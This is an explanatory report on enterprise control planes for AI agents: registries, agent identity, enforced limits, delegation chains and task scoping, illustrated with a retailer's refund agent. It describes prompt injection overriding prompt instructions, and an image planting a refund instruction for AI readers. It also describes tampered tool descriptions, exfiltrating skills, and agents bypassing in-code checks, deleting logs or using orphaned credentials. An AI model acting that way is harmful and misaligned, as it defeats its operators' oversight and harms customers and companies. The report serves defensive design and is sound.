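# Central governance platforms for enterprise AI agents: task limits, enforcement and audit trails

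## What a central governance platform for AI agents is

A central governance platform for AI agents is software a company uses to register its agents, limit each one to a defined task, check what each one tries to do against written rules, and record what happened. The industry often calls it an agent control plane. Companies adopt one when they have too many agents, from too many teams and suppliers, to track by hand. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), calls this agent sprawl and recommends that one central system issue and track every agent's identity and permissions.

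### Agents and tool calls

An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a sequence of actions to complete a task. IMDA notes that the definition is not settled, though most versions involve planning, deciding and acting over several steps. For example, an online retailer might have a customer service agent that may issue refunds under $500 on orders less than 90 days old. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, the model outputs a request for the order record. Software around the model fetches the record and adds it to the model's text input. The model then chooses the next step, such as requesting a photograph or issuing the refund. *Building effective agents*, a 2024 guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes most agents as little more than a language model using tools in a loop. The loop ends when the task is complete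 or when it reaches a stopping point that the developer set, such as a maximum number of rounds.

The model only produces text. To pay a refund, it writes a structured request that names a tool and its inputs (the refund tool, the order number, $45), and other software carries out the request. This is a tool call, meaning a request by an agent to an outside system, such as a database query, a payment or an email. A governance platform does much of its work after the model writes the request and before the payment is made.

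Agents and tools need a common format for these requests. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, is an open standard that agents use to find and call tools. A tool's operator runs a server that lists what the tool can do and what inputs it takes, and any agent that follows the standard can then use the tool. The Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation now oversees MCP. *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* (2026), from the technology research firm Forrester, puts downloads of MCP's developer kits at several million a month. A shared format also helps with control, because one checkpoint can read requests from many different agents. IMDA suggests filtering sensitive data and logging every interaction at this checkpoint. MCP defines how messages travel but leaves most security controls to whoever deploys it, so the company has to add those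 checks itself.

### Between a fixed workflow and an employee's login

Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow code paths written in advance, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps. A refund workflow might have four branches, and a tester can check all four before launch. Nobody can list every path an agent might take. On one run, an agent may handle the cracked-kettle ticket by looking up the order, issuing a refund and sending an apology. On the next, given an identical message, it may start with the courier's tracking page, find a note about a dropped parcel, and offer a replacement.

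Part of the difference is chance, because a language model normally picks each word with some randomness. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six national cyber security agencies, gives two more causes: variation in the text the model is working from and changes in the systems around it. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, call the ordered list of steps an execution path and report seeing paths that range from a handful of steps to thousands. They argue that nobody can verify an agent's behaviour at design time, because there is no single behaviour to verify. That seems right about verification, but testing is still useful. A few hundred trial runs would give the retailer a fair estimate of how often the agent goes wrong, though no guarantee about the next run.

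The variation comes with the flexibility that makes agents useful. If a customer writes that two of six glasses broke and a third was the wrong colour, most menus can't handle the complaint, but an agent can work out what to do. It is therefore tempting to go to the other extreme and give the agent everything a human employee has: the same login, customer records and power to issue credits.

The six agencies describe a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it gains the power to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made every request. In this pattern, which security specialists call a confused deputy, someone without authority gets an authorized program to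 act for them.

A governance platform is meant to let the model choose its steps, but only from a set the company has fixed beforehand. IMDA reports that most company deployments already combine fixed rules with some freedom for the model. The agencies advise caution, with agents used only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A refund agent does not easily fit that advice, because it moves money and reads customer records. The retailer uses the $500 and 90-day limits to keep each mistake small.

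### What a company can limit

Limits on an agent come in several kinds, and a company can tighten one while leaving another loose.

A task limit defines what the agent is working on. If the refund agent has a ticket about a cracked kettle, it may not handle another customer's order, even though the same refund tool would work on it. An action limit defines which tools the agent may call and with what inputs. For example, the agent may look up an order but not edit it, and it may refund $45 but not $600. A limit on unreviewed steps defines how many steps the agent may take before a person reviews its work. Without one, an agent that respects every other limit could still issue 400 small refunds overnight.

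IMDA makes a related distinction between an agent's action-space, which is what its tools and permissions let it do, and its autonomy, which is how much it decides for itself how to reach the goal. In its example, one version of a software engineering agent can search and read any file without asking but cannot change anything. Another can browse the web and modify files but needs a person's approval at each step. The first has more autonomy but a smaller action-space. Which is riskier depends on how sensitive the files are and how carefully the person reads the requests.

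### Instructing a model and enforcing a limit

The easiest way to limit an agent is to write the limit into its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each task. The retailer, for example, could include a line forbidding refunds of $500 or more. Kaptein and colleagues point out that such an instruction makes a forbidden action less likely but doesn't rule it out. The model may misread the instruction, or a customer's message may contain text that overrides it (an attack called prompt injection). If the model then requests the refund, nothing blocks it.

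Suppose the agent follows the instruction in 999 of 1,000 cases, and 20,000 customers a year ask for more than the limit. The retailer would expect about 20 forbidden refunds a year from ordinary error alone. An attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it, so the number could be far higher.

Enforcement puts the limit outside the model. A few lines of ordinary code compare the requested amount with 500 and block the call if it is too high, regardless of what text the model has read. IMDA recommends enforcement wherever feasible, so that a company blocks access to a tool rather than instructing the agent not to use it. As a compromise, many developers write checks into the agent's own program. Kaptein and colleagues consider these checks useful only as self-regulation, because an agent that can write code could in principle bypass them, and the company cannot audit or update them separately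 from the agent.

Outside enforcement works only for limits that somebody can write down exactly, such as "under $500". No exact rule can settle whether the kettle was really cracked or whether a reply to an angry customer was courteous. For risks that are hard to capture in fixed rules, such as harmful content, IMDA accepts that a second model may be the better safeguard. Simple permissions also ignore what an agent has already done. Kaptein and colleagues observe that an agent allowed to read a database and send email can combine the two to leak data without breaking either rule. A sensible company therefore keeps its instructions and adds enforcement for the limits that must not be broken.

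### Least privilege

The usual rule for how much to permit is the principle of least privilege, under which a program has only the privilege it needs to do its job. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credited the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. The standard wording comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which states that people as well as programs should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job."

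Their main reason was to limit damage, since an accident or error can do only as much harm as the permissions behind it allow. They also wanted to make misuse easier to investigate. When fewer programs hold a privilege, there are fewer to examine after somebody misuses it. Both reasons carry over easily to agents. The six agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and has write access across the whole file system, which is more than patching requires. Someone asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs.

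Two other rules from the 1975 paper matter almost as much for a governance platform. Levchenko (2017) reproduces them in *Principles*, slides for a computer security course at the University of California San Diego. Fail-safe defaults means that the system denies access unless it has explicitly been given permission to allow it, so a forgotten case leads to a refusal, which somebody soon notices. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, and that designers should be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about the same shortcut in agents, because an attacker can exploit an outdated approval if the system checks permissions only at start-up.

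Agents make least privilege harder to apply. The author of an ordinary program can read the code and list the permissions it needs. An agent's needs depend on steps the model has not chosen yet, so the smallest sufficient set of permissions is partly a guess. If the retailer grants too few, the agent gets stuck on legitimate tickets, but an attacker can exploit any extra permissions, and the agent can misuse them by mistake.

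### Why Forrester puts control outside

In December 2025, Forrester's *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market* divided the technology that companies buy for agents into three "planes". Developers make agents in the build plane, which supplies models, connections to tools and ways to test agents. The orchestration plane fits agents into business processes alongside people and ordinary software, and determines which steps happen and in what order. The control plane oversees the agents wherever they came from. Forrester defines it as a system that "inventories, governs, orchestrates, and assures heterogeneous AI agents across vendors and domains", and lists features including a catalogue of agents, central policies, monitoring, coordination and an auditable record. At the retailer, a development team might build the refund agent with one supplier's toolkit, and a ticketing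 system might assign it work. The control plane would hold the limits and records for that agent and for a recruitment agent from a different supplier.

The term "control plane" comes from networking, where a router's control plane determines where each packet of data should go and its data plane forwards it. Fiddler AI's *The Control Plane for AI Agents*, a vendor's guide, criticizes sellers for stretching the term to cover whatever they already had, from registries to dashboards; Microsoft, for one, applies it to its Agent 365 product. Forrester's early definition was loose because it used the word "orchestrates" for a plane that is supposed to be separate from orchestration. A newer Forrester definition, quoted by the vendor Airia, omits that word and covers oversight, governance and controls across a mixed collection of agents.

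Forrester's central argument is that control must sit outside the other two planes. When an agent or its environment behaves unpredictably, a company needs to be able to watch and intervene, and it cannot count on controls that run inside the failing system. A company with agents from several suppliers also needs one set of rules for all of them, and no single supplier's platform covers the others' agents. Forrester cites precedents at Airbnb, where guardrails separate from the service under test halt an experiment when its metrics drift too far, and at JPMorgan, where a risk group checks models independently of the teams that build them.

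The precedents are apt, but Airbnb separates software from other software while JPMorgan separates one group of staff from another, and a company could have either separation without the other. Neither is evidence that an outside platform works for agents. The engineering argument for such a platform is stronger than these examples, and it is also the argument for enforcing limits rather than instructing agents to follow them.

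Putting control outside has a practical drawback, though, which Forrester acknowledged a few months later. There is no mature standard for carrying an agent's identity and limits from the place where developers build it to the place where it runs, and no common format for a control plane to notify other systems that it has withdrawn a permission. Companies have to build those links by hand. Forrester polled 47 technology vendors in February 2026, and 79% of respondents called agent control planes a meaningful and distinct product category. Vendors have an obvious interest in that answer, so the 40% who reported customers actively asking to buy one may be stronger evidence.

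### One refund from start to finish

A customer of the retailer wants $620 back for an espresso machine that failed 40 days after the order. Before the refund agent went into service months ago, the customer service department entered it in the registry, the central list of agents, with its owner, purpose, permissions and tools (order lookup, refunds and messages to customers). An agent missing from the registry would get no access, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend.

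When the ticket comes in, the platform gives the agent permissions only for this task. The agent can read this customer's order, request a refund on it and write to the customer, but it can't access other orders.

The agent looks up the order, asks the customer two questions and calls the refund tool for $620. The call goes to the gateway, a server between agents and tools that tool calls must pass through, rather than straight to the payment system. The gateway passes the call to the policy engine, which uses written rules to decide whether an action may go ahead. The engine confirms that the agent is in the registry, that the task covers this order and that the order is less than 90 days old. It takes the date from the retailer's own database, because relying on a date supplied by the agent would let the model control whether the limit applied.

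The refund exceeds the limit. The retailer could have the engine refuse such calls outright, but its rule is to hold them for a person's approval. A supervisor receives a short request showing the order, the amount, the customer's complaint and the limit. IMDA advises keeping such requests brief and making the risk clear, because people given long logs tend to stop reading them. When the supervisor approves, the gateway releases the call and the payment system issues the refund.

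Meanwhile, the platform has been writing to the audit trail, a record of actions, decisions and approvals that lets someone else reconstruct what happened. The entry holds the agent's identity, the ticket, the exact call, the rule that stopped it, the supervisor's name and the time of each step. The entry for the $45 kettle is similar but has no supervisor's name, because the payment passes every rule and goes out without human review.

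## Registering agents and giving each one an identity

Before allowing a tool call, the platform has to identify the agent that made it and check what the company allows that agent to do. The registry holds each agent's identity and permissions. ABT Labs, a small research site, proposes keeping unregistered agents out by not giving them credentials, which are the keys or tokens that software uses to get into other systems.

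### An agent's life in the registry

The retailer's returns team starts with a proposal that describes the agent's job, lists its tools and names its owner. The owner should be a person rather than a department. Surace argues in Enterprise Security Tech, commenting on the six agencies' guidance, that a human owner must sign off on what each agent can do, which systems it can access and what risks it may take. ABT Labs would add an accountable executive, who can also find a new owner when the old one changes jobs.

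A declared purpose helps only if it is narrow. "Help customers" would justify almost any tool, but a reviewer can see, without understanding the model, that "Resolve refund requests on orders less than 90 days old" would not justify write access to the product catalogue. The reviewer also assigns a risk class based on the damage the agent could do, and the class determines who must approve the entry and how often they review it afterwards. The retailer rates the refund agent medium risk because its refund limit is low, and requires approval from the owner and a security reviewer.

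The approved entry might look like this:

| Field | Refund agent's entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | CS-014 |
| Owner | The returns manager, by name |
| Accountable executive | The head of customer operations, by name |
| Purpose | Resolve refund requests on orders less than 90 days old |
| Tools | Order lookup, including photographs (read only); refunds; messages to customers |
| Limits | Refunds under $500; a supervisor must approve anything larger |
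| Access | Its own credentials, or a representative's authority when a representative hands it a ticket |
| Delegation | May ask the photo-checking agent to view an order's photographs |
| Risk class | Medium |
| Definition hash | 9f2c…e71b, approved June 8, 2026 |
| Status | Active; next review December 8, 2026 |

If the agent starts refunding the wrong orders, the owner changes its status to suspended. The platform then stops issuing it credentials, but the agent may still hold valid ones. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), criticizes the common practice of giving agents long-lived keys. Such a key does not prove who is presenting it, and developers often leave copies in configuration files and logs. If the refund agent's credentials last 15 minutes, a suspension takes full effect within that time, even at systems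 that never check the registry. A permanent key would keep working until somebody cancelled it at every system that accepts it.

Retiring an agent requires the same clean-up. NIST warns that agents may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain more access, so a retired agent's leftover key is a risk even if that agent never runs again. The retailer should still keep the agent's entry and never reuse its identifier, because someone investigating a refund two years later will need to know what CS-014 was and what limits it had.

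### Detecting a changed agent

The reviewers approved an agent with a specific prompt, model and set of tools. If a developer later deletes the line that tells the agent to ask for a photograph, CS-014 keeps its name and credentials, but the reviewers have never seen the version now running. A hash of the definition is an easy way to detect such changes.

When an agent is approved, the platform writes its whole definition into one file, always in the same order, and hashes the file with a function such as SHA-256. SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing even one comma gives a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that matches. Each time the agent starts, the platform hashes the definition about to run and compares the result with the string in the registry. If the two differ,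 the agent gets no credentials. The platform has to do the hashing itself, because a tampered agent could report the old string.

The file should include each tool's full description as well as its name. Under MCP, the tool's operator writes the description that the model reads, and can change it without telling the retailer. If the operator added a sentence to the refund tool's description advising agents to split large refunds into several small ones, the agent might start behaving differently the same day, even though the retailer's own files hadn't changed.

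The hash changes whether someone corrects a spelling mistake or deletes a safety rule, so any mismatch sends the entry back to the owner. The owner compares the old and new text, reruns the tests and seeks approval for the new hash. Earlier test results don't carry over because even a short edit to a prompt can change how a model handles cases that look unrelated. The retailer should probably make re-registration quick for small edits. If approval takes two weeks, developers will be tempted to move the text they edit most out of the hashed file and into a separate document that the agent reads at start-up.

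Some changes to an agent don't alter its definition. A supplier can update a model without renaming it, and an operator can rewrite a tool's code without changing the tool's description. The retailer can reduce the risk from model updates by specifying a dated version, if the supplier offers one. With outside tools, the retailer mostly has to trust the operator and watch the results.

### Acting for a user or under its own credentials

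Microsoft distinguishes delegated access from own access. An agent with delegated access works on behalf of a user, like one that helps an employee organize an inbox. An agent with own access has its own credentials and permissions, like one that sorts support tickets without a user present. The refund agent mostly uses own access because tickets arrive at all hours, but it uses delegated access when a representative hands it a ticket.

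The same $45 refund leaves a different record in each case. If the agent uses its own access, the log shows that CS-014 paid the refund, and the registry identifies the returns manager, who accepted the agent's limits, as the person responsible. If it uses delegated access, the log should show that CS-014 paid the refund on behalf of a particular representative. The representative is responsible for handing over the ticket, while the returns manager is still responsible for how the agent works. If the agent refunds the wrong order, an investigator can use the log to find out whom to ask, but not to decide how to divide the blame.

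NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it. If the agent uses the representative's password instead, the log shows that the representative paid the refund, and nobody can later prove otherwise. NIST describes this practice as common and warns that it leaves gaps in accountability, especially in finance and health care, where a company needs records that the people involved can't plausibly deny. Employees create the same problem when they run an agent on a laptop under their own account.

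Giving an agent its own access creates a different risk. If any employee can send the refund agent a ticket, a trainee with no authority to issue refunds can get one paid by asking the agent. This is another case of the confused deputy problem, but without an outside attacker. Delegated access can prevent it if the platform checks the trainee's permissions as well as the agent's.

Even a good identifier can leave it unclear whether it refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes discussions at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, where engineers were still working out this distinction. On a busy morning, the retailer may have 40 copies of CS-014 running at once. If one of them reads a malicious message and starts misbehaving,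 the security team needs to know which copy it was, and would rather stop that one than all 40.

### Passing work to another agent

Agents can also delegate to other agents. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) argues that existing permission systems handle delegation badly because they check a single identity, typically that of the most recent caller, and discard the rest of the chain. Tallam's design keeps the whole chain and allows an action only if the person who started the task and every agent in the chain have permission for it. If K₀ is that person's set of permissions, and K₁ and K₂ are the sets held by two agents further down, the last agent may use only K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ K₂, the permissions that appear in all three. Each set must also be a subset of the one before, so authority cannot grow along the chain.

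Suppose a new representative, who may refund up to $300, receives a complaint about a $280 coffee grinder with a cracked case. The representative hands the ticket to the refund agent, which later asks the photo-checking agent to look at the customer's pictures.

| Holder | Permissions | Granted at | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | Read orders, view photographs, refund up to $300, message customers | 9:00 | 8 hours |
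| Refund agent | The same, but only for this order and this customer | 10:00 | 30 minutes |
| Photo-checking agent | View this order's photographs | 10:25 | 10 minutes |

The refund agent's registry entry allows refunds of almost $500, but on this ticket it can pay at most $300 because that is the limit of the representative's own authority. The photo-checking agent can't pay anything. If one of the pictures contains a printed instruction for any AI reading it to issue a refund, and the photo-checking agent obeys, the policy engine finds no refund permission at the last link in the delegation chain and blocks the call. If the refund agent tried to give the photo-checking agent permission to refund $400, the system would reject the grant as malformed.

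Expiry times are limited in the same way. The photo-checking agent's ten minutes would run until 10:35, but the refund agent's permissions end at 10:30. The engine removes expired permissions from every link before comparing them, so the photo-checking agent also loses access at 10:30. Without that step, an agent whose permissions were about to expire could extend a task by passing it to another agent.

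However, each link records the permissions its holder had at the moment of delegation. If the retailer withdraws the representative's refund authority at 10:05, the refund agent's grant still looks valid until 10:30. Tallam relies on short expiry times to limit this risk, and a company that needs a faster stop would have to suspend the agent. Shrinking authority also doesn't prevent errors caused by false information. If the photo-checking agent reports that an intact grinder is smashed, the refund agent may pay $280 without exceeding anyone's permissions.

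Of Tallam's five planes, the reasoning plane decides whether an action may go ahead, and the network, identity, endpoint and data planes carry out the decision. The reference implementation covers the core of the policy engine. In every trial, it kept delegated authority within bounds and produced records from which the decisions could be reconstructed. Each decision took less than ten microseconds, and the tamper-evident log worked as designed.

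These trials tested the engine against the architecture's own claims. Tallam leaves testing a full system on a live agent benchmark as the next step, and supports the paper's correctness claims with structural arguments rather than formal proofs. A perfect score is roughly what one would expect from code that intersects sets correctly. The speed of the check is a useful finding, although a real deployment would also need time to send each request across a network. The trials did not test whether companies would choose the right permissions at each link, which is the harder question.

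### Microsoft Agent 365 after Ignite

Microsoft's Agent 365 went on general sale on May 1, 2026 at $15 per user per month. As Microsoft described it during the preview, its registry lists agents that have a Microsoft identity, agents that the customer registers by hand, and shadow agents, which employees run without the IT department's knowledge. An agent may therefore be listed because someone reviewed it carefully or only because it was found on an employee's laptop.

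The identities come from Entra, the Microsoft service that many companies already use for employee sign-in. An Entra Agent ID gives an agent its own account, which is marked as an agent and listed in the same inventory as staff accounts. According to Microsoft's documentation, administrators can assign each agent a sponsor, control who may create agents, and use blueprints to apply standard security policies. Conditional Access, Entra's system of sign-in rules, can then grant or refuse access based on the agent's context and the resource it requests.

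Agent 365 uses Microsoft's security and device-management software to find unregistered agents. The May release began by searching Windows devices for OpenClaw, a personal agent that people install on their own computers. Customers in an early-access programme could see which machines had it and block the common ways of running it. Microsoft planned to add the coding agents GitHub Copilot CLI and Claude Code, and to map each agent's MCP servers, identities and the cloud resources it could reach. This kind of search covers only known agents on managed devices, so it would probably miss an employee pasting customer complaints into an agent on a personal phone.

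Links to other clouds have grown faster. In May, a preview feature let Agent 365 copy lists of agents from Amazon's and Google's platforms. Microsoft (2026) announced at its Ignite conference on November 17 that agents from connected platforms would automatically receive Entra Agent IDs, without code changes. These platforms include Salesforce, Databricks, Snowflake, SAP and ServiceNow, as well as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The rollout is due to finish in December. On some platforms, the connection can also show what an agent did and which tools it called.

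Many of the features closest to active control are still previews. Microsoft (2026) announced some of them separately, as part of Entra.

| Feature | Latest announced status |
|---|---|
| Oversight of agents acting for users, or in the background with own access | Generally available since May |
| Oversight of agents that join team workflows with own access | Public preview in May |
| Policy controls and blocking for agents on employees' devices | Public preview planned for June |
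| Entra Agent IDs for agents on other companies' platforms | Preview in November |
| A continuously updated risk view for each agent | Preview in November |
| Temporary privileges for agents, granted when needed | Preview in November |
| Access-policy templates for agents | Preview in November |

Microsoft reports that organizations have registered more than 50 million agents since the May launch, or about 250,000 a day. This is strong evidence of demand for an inventory but weaker evidence of governance, because connecting a platform registers its agents automatically, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. Microsoft called Agent 365 a control plane in May and "the observability platform for AI" in November, and the newer label better describes what a registry provides on its own.

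Suppose the refund agent runs on Salesforce and has an Entra Agent ID. When it signs in, the retailer knows the request came from something holding CS-014's credentials. The sign-in doesn't prove that the prompt is the approved one, that the returns manager has looked at the entry since June, or that the payment system accepts calls only through the gateway. An agent that has just read a malicious message still signs in with valid credentials. Flanagan writes that knowing which software is making a request reveals "remarkably little" about whether to allow it.

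### Why an identity stops at the vendor's edge

Logins are already easy to share between companies through standards such as OAuth 2.0, which lets one system grant another limited access. The portable standard that Forrester finds missing would also have to cover the agent's model, tools, permissions, spending ceiling and rules of behaviour.

The existing protocols do different jobs. MCP connects agents to tools. Google's Agent2Agent protocol uses "agent cards" to describe an agent's abilities to other agents. Microsoft's registry covers discovery and identity, but only within Microsoft's proprietary system. Decentralized identifiers, a web standard that doesn't depend on any one vendor, come closest to a portable identity, though Forrester found that their use was at an early stage and mostly between organizations. Forrester attributes the fragmentation to different design goals rather than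 competition. Competition may also play a part, since a registry that holds all of a company's agents makes it harder for the company to switch suppliers.

If the refund agent asks a courier's claims agent to pay for a broken kettle, the courier can verify a signed token. But the courier has no standard way to read the refund agent's full limits, or to find out if the retailer suspends that agent a minute later. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, an emerging specification for passing authorization details along a chain of calls. Authority can then narrow at each step, much as Tallam proposes.

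Portability could also reduce people's privacy. Flanagan worries that identifiers shared between services would let them piece together what a person's agents do in different parts of life, such as managing an illness or looking for a new job. A retailer can verify that a shopper's agent has authority to return a kettle without learning which other services the agent has used.

### Where the US standards work stands

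NIST is running two related efforts, neither of which binds companies. One began in February and produces voluntary guidelines to inform industry standards, supports open protocols, and funds research into agent identity and security, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). In August, PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reported intelligence official Doug Cossa as saying that federal agencies themselves still had no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

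The other effort is led by NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. Its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), sets out the centre's plans and asks for advice on basic questions, such as whether an agent's identity data should stay fixed or change with each task, how to issue and revoke the agent's keys, and how to tie its actions back to a person's authorization.

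The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a NIST conference session on November 10. NIST has since published the August post on common mistakes and, in October, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). The demonstration project was still only planned in November. Booth and colleagues intend it to end in a practice guide with worked examples, but they limit the initial work to agents inside an enterprise and exclude external agents from untrusted sources. The guide should therefore help the retailer manage CS-014, but it may offer little on how to treat an unfamiliar agent that requests a refund.

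## Limiting an agent's permissions to its task

The registry entry for CS-014 lists everything the refund agent may ever do. This list acts as a role ceiling, the fixed set of permissions that a department or job may ever use. On a ticket about one cracked kettle, the agent only needs to read one order, write to one customer and make one payment of at most $45. This smaller set of permissions is the task scope. If the platform grants the whole list on every ticket, a mistake or a planted instruction can lead the agent to misuse any permission on it. Working out the task scope before the agent starts is the hard part.

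### Why companies gave people permissions by role

Most companies use role-based access control to limit what staff can reach. An administrator attaches permissions to a role and then assigns the role to people, as Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*. At a retailer, for example, a new representative given the customer service role can open any order. Attribute-based access control adds conditions about the person, the object, the action and the environment, so the retailer could let representatives open orders only during their shifts. Even then, a representative can usually open far more orders than the current ticket requires.

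The retailer could in principle give each representative access to one order at a time, but somebody would have to grant and withdraw that access dozens of times a shift. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) says companies settled for roles to avoid this effort, even though least privilege has always referred to the current task. Roles leave a lot of access unused. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) cite a Microsoft analysis of cloud accounts that used only 1% of the permissions they held.

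An agent's written task can indicate which permissions it needs, although the agent has no fixed program that would show them in advance. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who tells a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code, saying that the work is done. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but have no other access to GitLab. Nobody could have written that rule before the developer made the request, but software can derive it afterward. Noyan expects the derivation to take milliseconds.

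If the developer then asks for a summary of the same issue, the platform can clear the agent's context and work out a new scope, which is safe but discards what the agent has learned. Or it can change the scope while keeping the context, which still contains text that strangers wrote, some of it perhaps to influence the change. Christodorescu and colleagues leave this as an open research problem, along with the problem that people often don't say exactly what they want.

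The refund agent is an easier case. The retailer's ticketing system already holds the order number and the customer's identity in separate fields, so a template can limit the agent to reading that order, refunding no more than its price and writing to that customer. No model has to predict the scope, as one would for a general assistant that accepts whatever an employee types. A company can therefore avoid some of the problem by running several narrow agents instead of one broad one, though it will have more registry entries to maintain.

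### Where a limit can apply

A platform can apply the scope at several points between the model and the data.

| Level | Limit on the kettle ticket | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | The model receives descriptions of only the order, refund and message tools | The agent misuses one of those tools |
| Single calls | The agent may call the refund tool once | It refunds the wrong order |
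| Arguments | The refund must be for this order and no more than $45 | It refunds a kettle that isn't broken |
| Returned data | The lookup returns the item, price and date, without card details or past orders | It repeats the remaining data to the wrong person |
| Delegation | The photo-checking agent may view only this order's pictures | It reports damage that isn't there |

Hiding the tools an agent doesn't need for its task is simple and seems to work fairly well. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recomputes results from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent's tools return. In one defence, a model reads the task description and picks the relevant tools before the agent starts. The planted instructions succeeded 6.5% of the time with this defence, compared with 40.2% under spotlighting,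 which marks untrusted text for the model. The agent completed 69.7% of ordinary tasks, against 67.1% with no defence, but that difference is too small to be meaningful on 76 tasks. A classifier that looks for injected instructions did almost as well against attacks (7.9%), but completion of ordinary tasks fell to 42.1%. All these runs used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o as the agent, so the exact rates may not carry over to newer models.

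A model could still guess the name of a hidden tool, so something outside the model must also refuse the call. Surapani and colleagues favor deciding at each tool call, because identity, permission and purpose can all be checked together there. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a particularly strict version. Each agent runs in a sealed compartment, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, refuses any call to a function that the compartment hasn't been granted. For each AgentDojo task, the researchers granted the functions used in the benchmark's own solution. The experiment therefore tests whether the barrier holds once permissions have been chosen.

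Limits on tool-call arguments are more precise, but easier to get wrong. A company can write them in a policy language such as Cedar. *aiAuthZ* (2026) reports a test on AgentDojo's banking tasks of a rule that allowed payments only to known payees. Completion of ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80% with both models, because the rule blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee. The rule also blocked seven calls prompted by the attacks, but both models resisted the attacks well enough that none succeeded even without it. In this small test (20 pairs of tasks and attacks for each condition), the rule reduced task completion with no measurable security benefit, though it would have one with a model that is easier to fool.

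Companies easily overlook the data a tool returns, because reading seems harmless. If a refund agent's order lookup returns the customer's whole record, the agent's context contains a home address and five years of purchases, and any later message could leak them. If the lookup returns only the fields a refund requires, the other data never reaches the model, so the agent can't leak it.

### Over-grants and under-grants

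A scope is wrong if it gives the task a permission it doesn't need (an over-grant) or withholds one it does need (an under-grant).

A permission can be necessary for one task and excessive for another. In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are bundles of instructions and code that people install to extend an agent. One skill keeps a local record of a person's work sessions and charts them. When a user asks for the last week's chart, the skill also directs the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and collect the computer's command history. Sending the report would be fine if the user had asked for it. Wu and colleagues found actions that went beyond the user's task in 6,590 of 68,312 skills, or just under 10%.

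People notice missing permissions much sooner than excess ones. If an agent handling returns has too few permissions, the ticket stalls, the customer complains and the returns team asks for wider permissions the same afternoon. Excess permissions cause no trouble unless an attacker exploits them or a mistake involves them. A company that adjusts permissions only after complaints will therefore tend to widen them over time.

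*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites AuthBench, a benchmark that has models infer a task's permissions before the work starts. Even frontier models left out access that the task required while including access that it didn't. Making such a model more cautious overall would reduce the unnecessary access, but the model would also leave out more of the access that the task requires.

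### Noyan's test of task scopes

Noyan measured both errors in a test with 600 written tasks. The tasks come from an earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), and are set at TechCorp, an invented software company whose six departments include Engineering, Security, and Data and Analytics. A language model wrote the tasks from the company's policy without seeing the list of permissions. A separate call to a model then labelled each task with the smallest set of permissions it required. Separating the steps stopped the model from writing tasks to suit the labels.

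There are 15 permissions, such as reading the company database, sending email outside the company and writing to Slack. The system grants a permission only if three sources agree:

- The role ceiling lists what the department may ever use.
- The task classifier, a separate model that the agent can't influence directly, reads the request and predicts what it requires.
- The prohibition rules remove one permission from any pair that company policy doesn't allow together.

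The ceilings were hard to draft. In the first batch, 46 requests described plausible work but required something that the department's ceiling left out. For example, three departments regularly received outside email, but their ceilings didn't let agents read it. Noyan widened some ceilings, clarified the policy elsewhere and regenerated the tasks, which left three violations. A real company could similarly test its ceilings against a sample of past requests before enforcing them.

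To compare controls, Noyan puts each permission in a risk tier and gives the riskiest the most weight. Four permissions count 3 each, eight count 2 and three count 1. An agent that holds all 15 permissions has an exposure of 4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31.

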